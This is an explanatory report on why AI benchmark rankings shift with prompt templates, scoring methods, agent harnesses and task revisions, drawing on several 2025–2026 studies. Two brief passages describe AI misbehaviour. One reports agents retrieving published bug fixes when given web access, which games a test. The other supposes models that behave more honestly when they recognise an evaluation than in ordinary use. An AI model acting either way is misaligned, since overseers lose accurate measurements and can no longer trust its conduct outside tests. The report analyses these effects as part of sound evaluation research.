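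No single instruction is the correct one, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. Someone building an application with a fixed prompt can look for each model's best score. A model's developer should report its average, which reflects how well it copes with different wordings. The choice affects the ranking on LMENTRY, where LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones when each used its best instruction, but trailed them on average.

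### Scoring by likelihood and by generated text

An evaluator can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. *Likelihood scoring* compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable as its answer, without the model writing anything. The other way is to let the model write a response and have a program extract the answer from it.

Likelihood scoring has several versions. In *symbol scoring*, the prompt lists all the options and the software compares the probabilities of their letters. *Hybrid scoring* uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. *Cloze scoring* presents the question with one option at a time, so an option's position or letter can't affect its score.

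Changing the prompt format or scoring method reorders models because it removes some advantages and creates others. Under cloze scoring, a model that strongly prefers one answer letter may do better relative to its rivals, while a model with much practice at lettered questions may do worse. Yi-6b again fell from 3rd place to 7th or 8th when Alzahrani and colleagues used cloze scoring. Most models score lower under this method, which also isn't a true multiple-choice test. The researchers recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise but acknowledge that its rankings are still not fully robust.

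An early public case came in 2023, when different implementations of MMLU gave different scores to the same models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Alzahrani and colleagues cite the company's account of it as an example of small changes in prompting and scoring invalidating particular models' results.

Extracting answers from written responses can also shift scores. If the program looks for "Answer: B", a model that writes "I would choose the second option" gets no credit even when it is right. The loss depends on how often each model departs from the expected format, and a new prompt can change that for one model but not another.

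### SafetyRepro

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied several of these choices together. It tested three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, on five benchmarks related to alignment. TruthfulQA covers truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest covers the refusal of harmless requests.

Each configuration combines one of four prompt templates with zero, three or five solved examples. When the models write answers, they either always choose the most probable next word or sample at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7 (higher is more random), which gives 36 configurations. Likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so it adds only 12. CrowS-Pairs works only with likelihood scoring, so it has 12 in all. With three models, the grid has 612 cells, each holding one model's score on one benchmark under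 one configuration.

For any two models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first scores higher and N₋ the number in which the second does. The flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / number of configurations.

The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations in which they rank in the less common order. It is 0 if the order never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if each model leads in half of the configurations. The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models. The third column shows how many of the six possible orders of the three models occur.

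| Benchmark | Flip rate, all configurations | Orders found | Flip rate, written answers | Flip rate, likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 | 0.361 | 0.000 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 | 0.361 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 | 0.361 | 0.167 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 | n/a | 0.250 |

For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations reverse the more common order, so the leader in one configuration is a poor guide to the leader in another. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring method. With no solved examples and no random sampling, the three models rank as follows, from first to last.

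| Template | Written answers | Likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Yi, Mistral, Qwen | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed | Qwen, Yi, Mistral | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two scoring methods measure different things, so the high flip rate on TruthfulQA combines a change in what the test measures with instability in one kind of measurement. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the flip rate for written answers alone is at least as high as the overall rate, so mixing the methods doesn't explain the flips.

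An evaluator can rank the three models in all six possible orders on XSTest without changing any questions. One of those orders depends on sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which Li and colleagues treat as less standard than the other settings. The reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappear if we leave out the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

Flip rates count a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20 points. Each benchmark had fewer than 300 items, so a score near 70% has a standard error of 2.7 points, and some reversals may be swaps between nearly equal models. The researchers drew three random subsets of the TruthfulQA items and found the same rankings in all four configurations of the last table, apart from one tie. But each subset contained 80% of the items, so the subsets overlapped heavily and their rankings could hardly have differed much.

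Some configurations may also be poor tests. On both ToxiGen and XSTest, every model's lowest score was 0.505. A model would score about that if it gave the same answer to every item and that answer was correct for about half of them. A reversal matters only if both configurations are reasonable ways of running the benchmark.

The study also divides the variation in written-answer scores between the models and the settings. On BBQ, the settings alone account for 34.7% of the variation and the choice of model for 9.1%. On ToxiGen the figures are 26.6% and 1.8%, on XSTest 22.2% and 9.3%, and on TruthfulQA 18.7% and 25.4%. These comparisons suggest that scores are hard to reproduce, but they don't measure how easily ranks reverse, because the effect of a setting alone shifts every model's score by the same amount. Reversals come from interactions between model and setting. Interactions account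 for 41% to 54% of the variation in the study, but that share also includes interactions between settings, which affect all models equally.

Software bugs can also affect some models' scores more than others'. An earlier version of the researchers' code cut the ends off long prompts, sometimes removing the test question. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by up to 51 points. Yi's average rose by 3.5 points, while Mistral's fell by 1.0 and Qwen's by 0.6.

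In a separate case study, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM-lite and 67.7% in Inspect AI, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM-lite and 68.3% in Inspect AI, a gap of 22.7 points. The packages score answers differently. On TruthfulQA, for example, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect AI compares the probabilities of the answer letters. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling differences would normally explain only a few points.

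A single model can't show a rank reversal, and if each package shifted every model's score equally, the models would rank the same in every package. But if two models were scored with different packages, a 20-point lead could come entirely from the packages, even if both developers reported the same prompt format and number of examples.

Li and colleagues stress that all of these results have a narrow scope. They compressed the models to four bits per parameter to run them on consumer hardware, used one set of items per benchmark and chose the configurations by hand. The flip rates therefore don't estimate how often published rankings are wrong, and they don't cover closed or much larger models. A small extension to Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B had mixed results. Across four basic configurations, the range of scores on XSTest was narrower for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one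 (6.8 points versus 34.6), but on TruthfulQA it was wider (63.1 versus 49.4). Yi showed the same pattern.

### How much rigid scoring explains

Better scoring might remove much of this instability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of prompt sensitivity have often mistaken a fault in the scoring for a fault in the models. They tested four open and three closed models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. The rigid method used likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and rule-based matching for open-ended ones. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the two answers matched.

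Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the order of the models was stable by averaging the rank correlation between every pair of templates. The table compares the two scoring methods on the same models.

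| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for rigid scoring on NarrativeQA. On SimpleQA, which has no rule-based scoring, the correlation with the judge was 0.81.

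The paper's main rank correlations for the judge are higher, at 0.90 to 0.95 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, because they include the closed models. Those models scored clearly above the open ones on ARC-Challenge, and pairs of models with very different scores raise a rank correlation, so the table gives the fairer comparison.

The improvement is still large, which supports the claim that rigid scoring produces many rank reversals. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, though, the type of answer changed along with the scoring method, because the judge scored written answers and the rigid method used likelihoods. A language model judge isn't essential for stable rankings, since on MATH, rules that accepted equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

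Rigid scoring also exaggerated the gap between two older models. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 37% across the prompts with rigid scoring and 56% with the judge, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 averaged 61% and 63%. Mistral's lead was 24 points with rigid scoring but 7 with the judge, because rigid scoring rejected many more of Llama's correct answers.

A judge can make mistakes too, but this one was given the correct answer, so its grading required less subjective judgment than grading an essay does. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the results. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 600 answers per benchmark. Chance-corrected agreement between the students' majority verdict and the judge was 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA.

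Some prompt sensitivity remains after better scoring. With four models, a single swap between neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.8, so the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, means that the order often changed by more than that. By the students' marks, Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of GPQA Diamond questions. Hua and colleagues conclude from such figures that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where changing the template changed whether Gemma-2 was right on almost half of the questions.

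Rigid scoring could also account for some of the reversals in *SafetyRepro*, which used no judge. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the configurations where the program extracted an answer from at least 95% of each model's responses. These configurations still produced all six orders on XSTest, and the highest flip rate fell only from 0.292 to 0.282. This rules out missing answers as the main cause, but the program may have misread some of the answers it extracted.

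A judge also wouldn't correct a model's preference for one answer position. If a model chooses B because it favours B, the judge will mark that choice accurately, and the model will still gain or lose points depending on where the right answers are. Hua and colleagues kept the options in the same order in all their multiple-choice templates, so their results don't show how stable the rankings would be if the order changed.

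## Rank reversals caused by the agent harness

An agent works through a task in many steps. To fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. The model only produces text. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, turns that text into actions and returns the results to the model. It also determines which tools the model can use, what happens after an error and when the run ends. It manages the *context*, the text the model can see at each step, by cutting or summarising earlier work.

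As with prompts, only effects that differ between models can reverse a ranking.

### Why a harness suits some models better than others

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared records of the same models attempting the same tasks in different harnesses. Models started almost all repairs themselves, so success often depended on whether the harness showed them that something had gone wrong.

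PI, a harness with few features, sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs, the model waited on a final command that never finished, with no sign that anything was wrong. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands, so it does well in PI. Another harness, OpenHands, ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of which were Kimi K3's, because Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to be inserted. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

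Each of these rules affects only the models that make the corresponding error, so it can't shift every model's score by the same amount. In the linear model, the harness changes the items' intercepts by different amounts for different models.

A harness can also change which skill a task measures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks ask an agent to reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure 1% of the time in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 56% of the time in another harness, CORE-Agent. Agents that turned to figures after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time. If a task tests code repair in one harness and figure reading in another, even configural invariance is doubtful.

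In the extreme case, the harness does so much of the task that the models all tie. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, which asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. The loadings were effectively zero, meaning that scores barely depended on the models' ability. Seven models submitted identical data on the task that the researchers re-examined. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while two leading models scored 97.5.

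The original scorer was also faulty, because it checked the format of the records but not whether they were correct. Correcting the scorer alone left all seven models tied. When the researchers also let the models make the decisions, scores ranged from 0 to 1.

### Large effects that leave the order alone

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness, so Claude led by 22 points in each. A third model, o4-mini, scored nearly 48 points lower, so its gaps with the other two changed.

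The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has 500 tasks and accepts entries from any developer. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the model and harness behind each entry where they could. For models entered with at least two harnesses, scores in the best and worst harness differed by a median of 15.6 percentage points. Within a single harness, the best and worst models differed by a median of 12.0 points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points.

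The choice of harness doesn't account for all of the 15.6 points. When developers entered the same model and harness more than once, the scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. In the largest case, three entries with the same model and harness names solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so you can't tell much from a harness's name about which version ran.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also fitted a purely additive equation,

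score = overall average + harness effect + model effect,

to 20 combinations of ten harnesses and seven models. It explains 98.9% of the variation. If it were exactly right, no change of harness could reorder the models. But the equation has 16 free parameters for 20 scores, and with that many it would explain about 79% of pure noise on average. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowers the figure to about 95%.

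Direct tests are more informative, and in six of nine, the difference between two harnesses depended on the model. In two of the comparisons, the better harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one for GPT-4o. Reversing the order of harnesses needn't reverse the order of models. For example, if model X scores 60% in one harness and 50% in another, while model Y scores 20% and 30%, each model does better in a different harness, but X leads in both.

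All of this evidence is observational. Teams choose a model and a harness together and put different amounts of work into tuning them. Only 61 of the 134 entries have a usable model label.

### Reversals among frontier models

Li, Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of five models, each in four harnesses and on three benchmarks, for a total of 60 configurations. They added six more in which Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra ran in its developer's own harness. The table gives the percentage solved of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

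| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Average of all five models | Claude's lead over GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 34.6 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 31.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 31.7 | 27.9 | −30.2 |

Claude ranks first in OpenHands and third in PI and DeepSeek Harness. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rank fourth and fifth in every harness. The average over the five models changes by less than 7 points across harnesses, while the gap between Claude and GPT changes by 38. An evaluator who looked only at each harness's average effect would miss most of the changes in ranking.

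Each configuration has one counted run, so chance matters. If the two models' results on a task were independent, each gap between them would have a standard error of almost 9 points. GPT's lead in PI is more than three times that, while Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, less than one standard error. We can be fairly sure that the gap depends on the harness, but much less sure that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

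The other two benchmarks support the interaction. On 120 general terminal tasks, Claude led by 4.2 points in OpenHands and trailed by 7.2 in PI. On 99 professional tasks, GPT led in all four harnesses, by 0.7 points in OpenHands and 8.2 in PI. So on all three benchmarks, Claude did best relative to GPT in OpenHands and worst in PI. If the order of the harnesses were random, the other two benchmarks would both have the same best and worst harnesses for Claude as Terminal-Bench 4 about once in 144 cases.

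CORE-Bench v1.1 has a similar case. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20. In another harness, OpenCode, GPT-5.4 solved 33 and Opus solved 32. Opus's 19-task lead disappeared, but GPT-5.4's one-task lead is no evidence that it is better in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort in OpenCode and at medium in CORE-Agent, so the harness may not account for the whole change.

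*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) estimates interactions between model and harness with a regression on the log-odds of success on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. In one part of the data, moving from the first harness to the third raises the log-odds by 1.29 for the reference model and lowers them by 0.84 for Haiku, a weaker model. GPT-5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.43 log-odds in the first harness and behind it by 0.24 in the third. The 0.24 deficit depends on two interaction estimates, each with a standard error of about 0.30, so the evidence for an interaction is stronger than the evidence for a reversal.

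### Comparing a change of harness with a rerun

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore asked whether changing the harness alters results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and repeated many of the runs. The agents had no web access because, in early runs that allowed it, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published bug fix.

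On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning them. On a set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Those four models ranked in the same order in all three harnesses.

Liu and Han did find exceptions, which depended on the model. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, whose responses often hit the output limit, after which OpenCode doesn't let the model continue. On the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 hard tasks over two runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview averaged 22.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash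 averaged 27.

These results don't contradict those of Li, Zhou and colleagues, who used different tasks and mostly different models and harnesses. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, which may give time limits and error handling more chances to affect the results. But Liu and Han's reruns are a good reason to distrust reversals based on small samples, including several that researchers cite as evidence.

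On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four harnesses. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each harness, once per task. The largest change in any model's score was 0.267, or four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

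Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. They compared the order of each pair of models across each pair of harnesses. The order reversed in six of the nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three harnesses. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 reversals. The gaps between models were 0.5 to 5 points, too small to establish with 100 tasks.

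The same experiment found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. The researchers had chosen models with similar scores, which keeps the variance between models low. Most of the variance between harnesses came from a change that helped all three models, and such a change doesn't affect their order.

Other small studies show a stable order or are inconclusive. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that Qwen 3.6 Plus beat MiniMax M2.5 in all three harnesses they tried, by 4 to 10 points on 50 tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses for compliance with banking conduct rules, with 156 cases per combination. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The differences in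 harness effects between models were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning about tests with a single harness.

### How well rankings agree between harnesses

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this agreement for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They split the variation in results into parts due to models, tasks, harnesses and their combinations. Their *inter-scaffold reliability* is

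(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + H + E/n),

where M is the variance between models, T measures how far models differ in which tasks suit them, H measures how far models differ in which harnesses suit them, E is the remaining variance and n is the number of tasks. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't enter the formula. The result is 1 if two harnesses always agree about the differences between models and close to 0 if they share almost nothing.

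The estimates range from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of CORE-Bench v1.1. These intervals are very wide. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so even thousands of runs provide little information about how harnesses in general differ.

The high agreement on CORE-Bench Hard can be consistent with the 19-task lead that vanished in OpenCode. Hardy and colleagues used 34 models on that benchmark, and a wide spread of ability raises overall agreement even if two particular models react very differently to a harness. The later study also used revised tasks and newer models. As with near ties on other benchmarks, overall agreement is weak evidence about any one pair of models.

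### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is neutral between providers, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

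Astra's 62.7% is the score to use for comparing models, and the foundation uses it that way. In July 2026 it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. If Opus 5 ran on the same harness, Astra outperformed it by about 32 points under equal conditions. That claim about performance is sound, but a neutral harness doesn't necessarily suit both models equally well. OpenHands and PI also support models from many developers, yet Claude's score relative to GPT's on Terminal-Bench 4 differs by 38 points between the two harnesses.

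The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra and OpenAI's context management, as a system, can do almost everything in the benchmark. Comparing it with the 62.7% shows how much the change of harness added for this model. Comparing it with Opus 5's 30.16% would credit Astra with the harness's contribution.

Astra's scores on two harnesses can't show a rank reversal without a second model's scores on both, and that model's Provider Adapter score would have to use its own developer's features. Even then, the second model could beat Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter by at most 0.1 points. A more likely mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. If the second model scored 70% with its own adapter, it would appear to beat Astra's 62.7% on the other harness, even though Astra scored 99.9% with its own adapter.

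The two scores also don't establish the claim in The Next Web's headline (September 2026), *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the harness may help only a model that can use it. Running a much weaker model on the same adapter would be a useful check. If it also scored close to 100%, the harness would account for most of the performance, as it did in the trade-data benchmark.

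### One fixed harness or a ranking of systems

Some researchers want every model tested in the same harness. Differences in tools and stopping rules then can't be mistaken for differences between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recommends mini-SWE-agent as the shared harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs as valid, one that uses a fixed harness and one that tests every model in several harnesses.

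The objection to a standard harness is that the choice of harness can decide which model wins. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 would rank first if everyone had to use OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra would rank first if everyone had to use PI. Developers could also train their models for the standard harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A standard harness would reward such training even if it didn't help users of other software.

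The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of harness affects stronger models less. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. On one measure of success, stronger models varied less between harnesses (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73), but not when only full credit counted as success (+0.16).

Vats and Golev would instead rank each combination of model and harness as one system. Their strongest argument is that the choice of harness can greatly change the cost. For a given model, the harnesses they tested differed by at most 8 points in success, but by a factor of about 40 in tokens (units of text) processed per solved task. A buyer therefore can't work out the price from the model's name alone. Systems are also easier to rank reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for systems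 and 0.148 to 0.841 for models considered apart from their harnesses.

However, a company can't tell from a ranking of systems which model to put into its own harness. The ranking also goes out of date quickly, since new versions of popular harnesses come out more than twice a day. Even the connection between a harness and the benchmark can largely determine the result. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Letting every developer supply its own harness doesn't guarantee each model's best result either. In the comparison by Li, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra never did best with Codex, its developer's own harness.

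A company that will deploy a particular combination of model and harness should test that combination. Claiming that one model is more capable than another requires results from several harnesses, and adding tasks is no substitute. On Online-Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, according to Hardy and colleagues. By their formula, also doubling the number of harnesses would raise it to about 0.27.

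Evaluators who do have several harnesses must still decide how to combine the results. On Terminal-Bench 4 the decision changes which model leads.

| Comparison | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 57.1% | 49.2% | Claude, by 7.9 points |
| Average over the four shared harnesses | 40.9% | 54.0% | GPT, by 13.1 points |
| Best harness for each model | 57.1% | 60.3% | GPT, by 3.2 points |

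A model's average score across harnesses is useful to someone who doesn't know which harness they will use. Its best score is useful to someone who wants to know what the model can be made to do, such as a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities. The best score is biased upwards, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, and the bias grows with the number of harnesses tried. A fair comparison of best scores tries the same number of harnesses with each model, then reruns each model with its best harness.

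## Trend lines across model generations

A trend line compares models in order of release, with each generation as a group. It shows growth in a trait only if every generation is given the same items, with the same loadings and intercepts. A change in any of these is called *drift*, a failure of invariance over time that can produce a convincing trend even when the trait has not changed.

Suppose a developer releases four generations of model B, all with a trait mean of 0. Answers to item 4 leak further into the training data with each generation, which raises the item's intercept by 1.2 each time.

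| Generation | Items 1 to 3 (each) | Item 4 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

The composite rises in a straight line by 0.3 per generation, although skill does not change. If the trait mean also rose by 0.2 per generation, the composite would rise by 0.5, and drift would account for 60% of the slope. An invariance test could detect this drift, but it could not detect a rise of 0.3 in every item's intercept.

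Unequal loadings change the slope of the trend line. In the next table, the trait mean rises by one unit per generation, from 0 to 3, and only item 4's loading varies.

| Item 4's loading in generations 1 to 4 | Composite | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.00, 6.00, 7.00, 8.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.00, 5.88, 6.75, 7.63 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 5.00, 5.94, 6.75, 7.44 | 0.94, 0.81, 0.69 |
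| 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 5.00, 6.06, 7.25, 8.56 | 1.06, 1.19, 1.31 |

A low, constant loading makes the line less steep but leaves it straight, so an analyst can still tell whether progress sped up. A loading that changes between generations bends the line, so steady progress looks like a slowdown or an acceleration.

### Where drift comes from

Newer models have had more chances to train on an old benchmark's items. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, tested nine widely used benchmarks for drift by model release year and found it in six. Leaked items would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

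Leakage of test tasks into training data is hard to tell apart from skill. METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR (2026) left these out in a March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be very good at optimisation, in which case the high estimate reflects the choice of tasks.

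Ceilings affect trends too, because near 100% the trend line flattens even if the trait keeps rising. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, at least one developer's models had reached 80%, and developers tended to stop using a benchmark once their scores were high. A time horizon has no upper limit, so a ceiling makes the estimate uncertain instead of flattening the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

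Evaluators also change the items and the protocol. For version 1.1 of its time horizons, announced in January, METR (2026) updated 53 tasks and moved to a different harness. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old harness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 minutes in the old harness to 164 in the new one. Adding the same amount to every model's score can't correct for such a change. The effect was small on the new tasks, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes in the old harness and 119 in the new one.

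Test recognition is a particular problem for measures of dispositions, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. Suppose every generation of a model is honest in 70% of ordinary conversations and in 95% of conversations it identifies as tests. If successive generations recognise 20%, 50% and 80% of the test scenarios, their honesty scores are 75%, 82.5% and 90%, although their conduct in ordinary use hasn't changed. Keeping the scenarios the same doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, since published scenarios become easier to recognise once discussions of them enter the training data. A useful check is to score the same models on invented scenarios and on material from real use. If only the scores on invented scenarios rise, recognition is a likely reason. The capability benchmarks in the cases below don't measure the size of this effect.

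### METR's time horizons

METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Human working time gives the scale a unit, which most benchmarks lack.

The January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had them on the old version.

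| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones, although neither model changed. The update therefore changed the ratios between models' horizons as well as their overall level. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven models and estimated a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). With a slope of 1, the update would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives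 137 days, close to the new figure of 131.

Most of the change in the doubling time thus comes from the tasks. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calls the much faster estimate of AI progress the most relevant news from the update. The new estimate may well be better, and METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but it is a revised description of past progress, not evidence that progress sped up between the two versions.

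Horizons from before METR's update (version 1.0) can't be validly compared with horizons from after it (version 1.1), so a trend line that mixes them isn't valid either. The seven models for which METR lists both values rank in the same order in both versions. The evidence of acceleration also holds, since in both versions the doubling time since 2024 is about a third shorter than the doubling time since 2023. Stretching the scale changes both doubling times by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

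Human working time would keep the scale fixed across different sets of tasks if the times were accurate and if tasks that take people equally long were equally hard for AI models. But people had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks. Researchers estimated the missing times, and METR finds that 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

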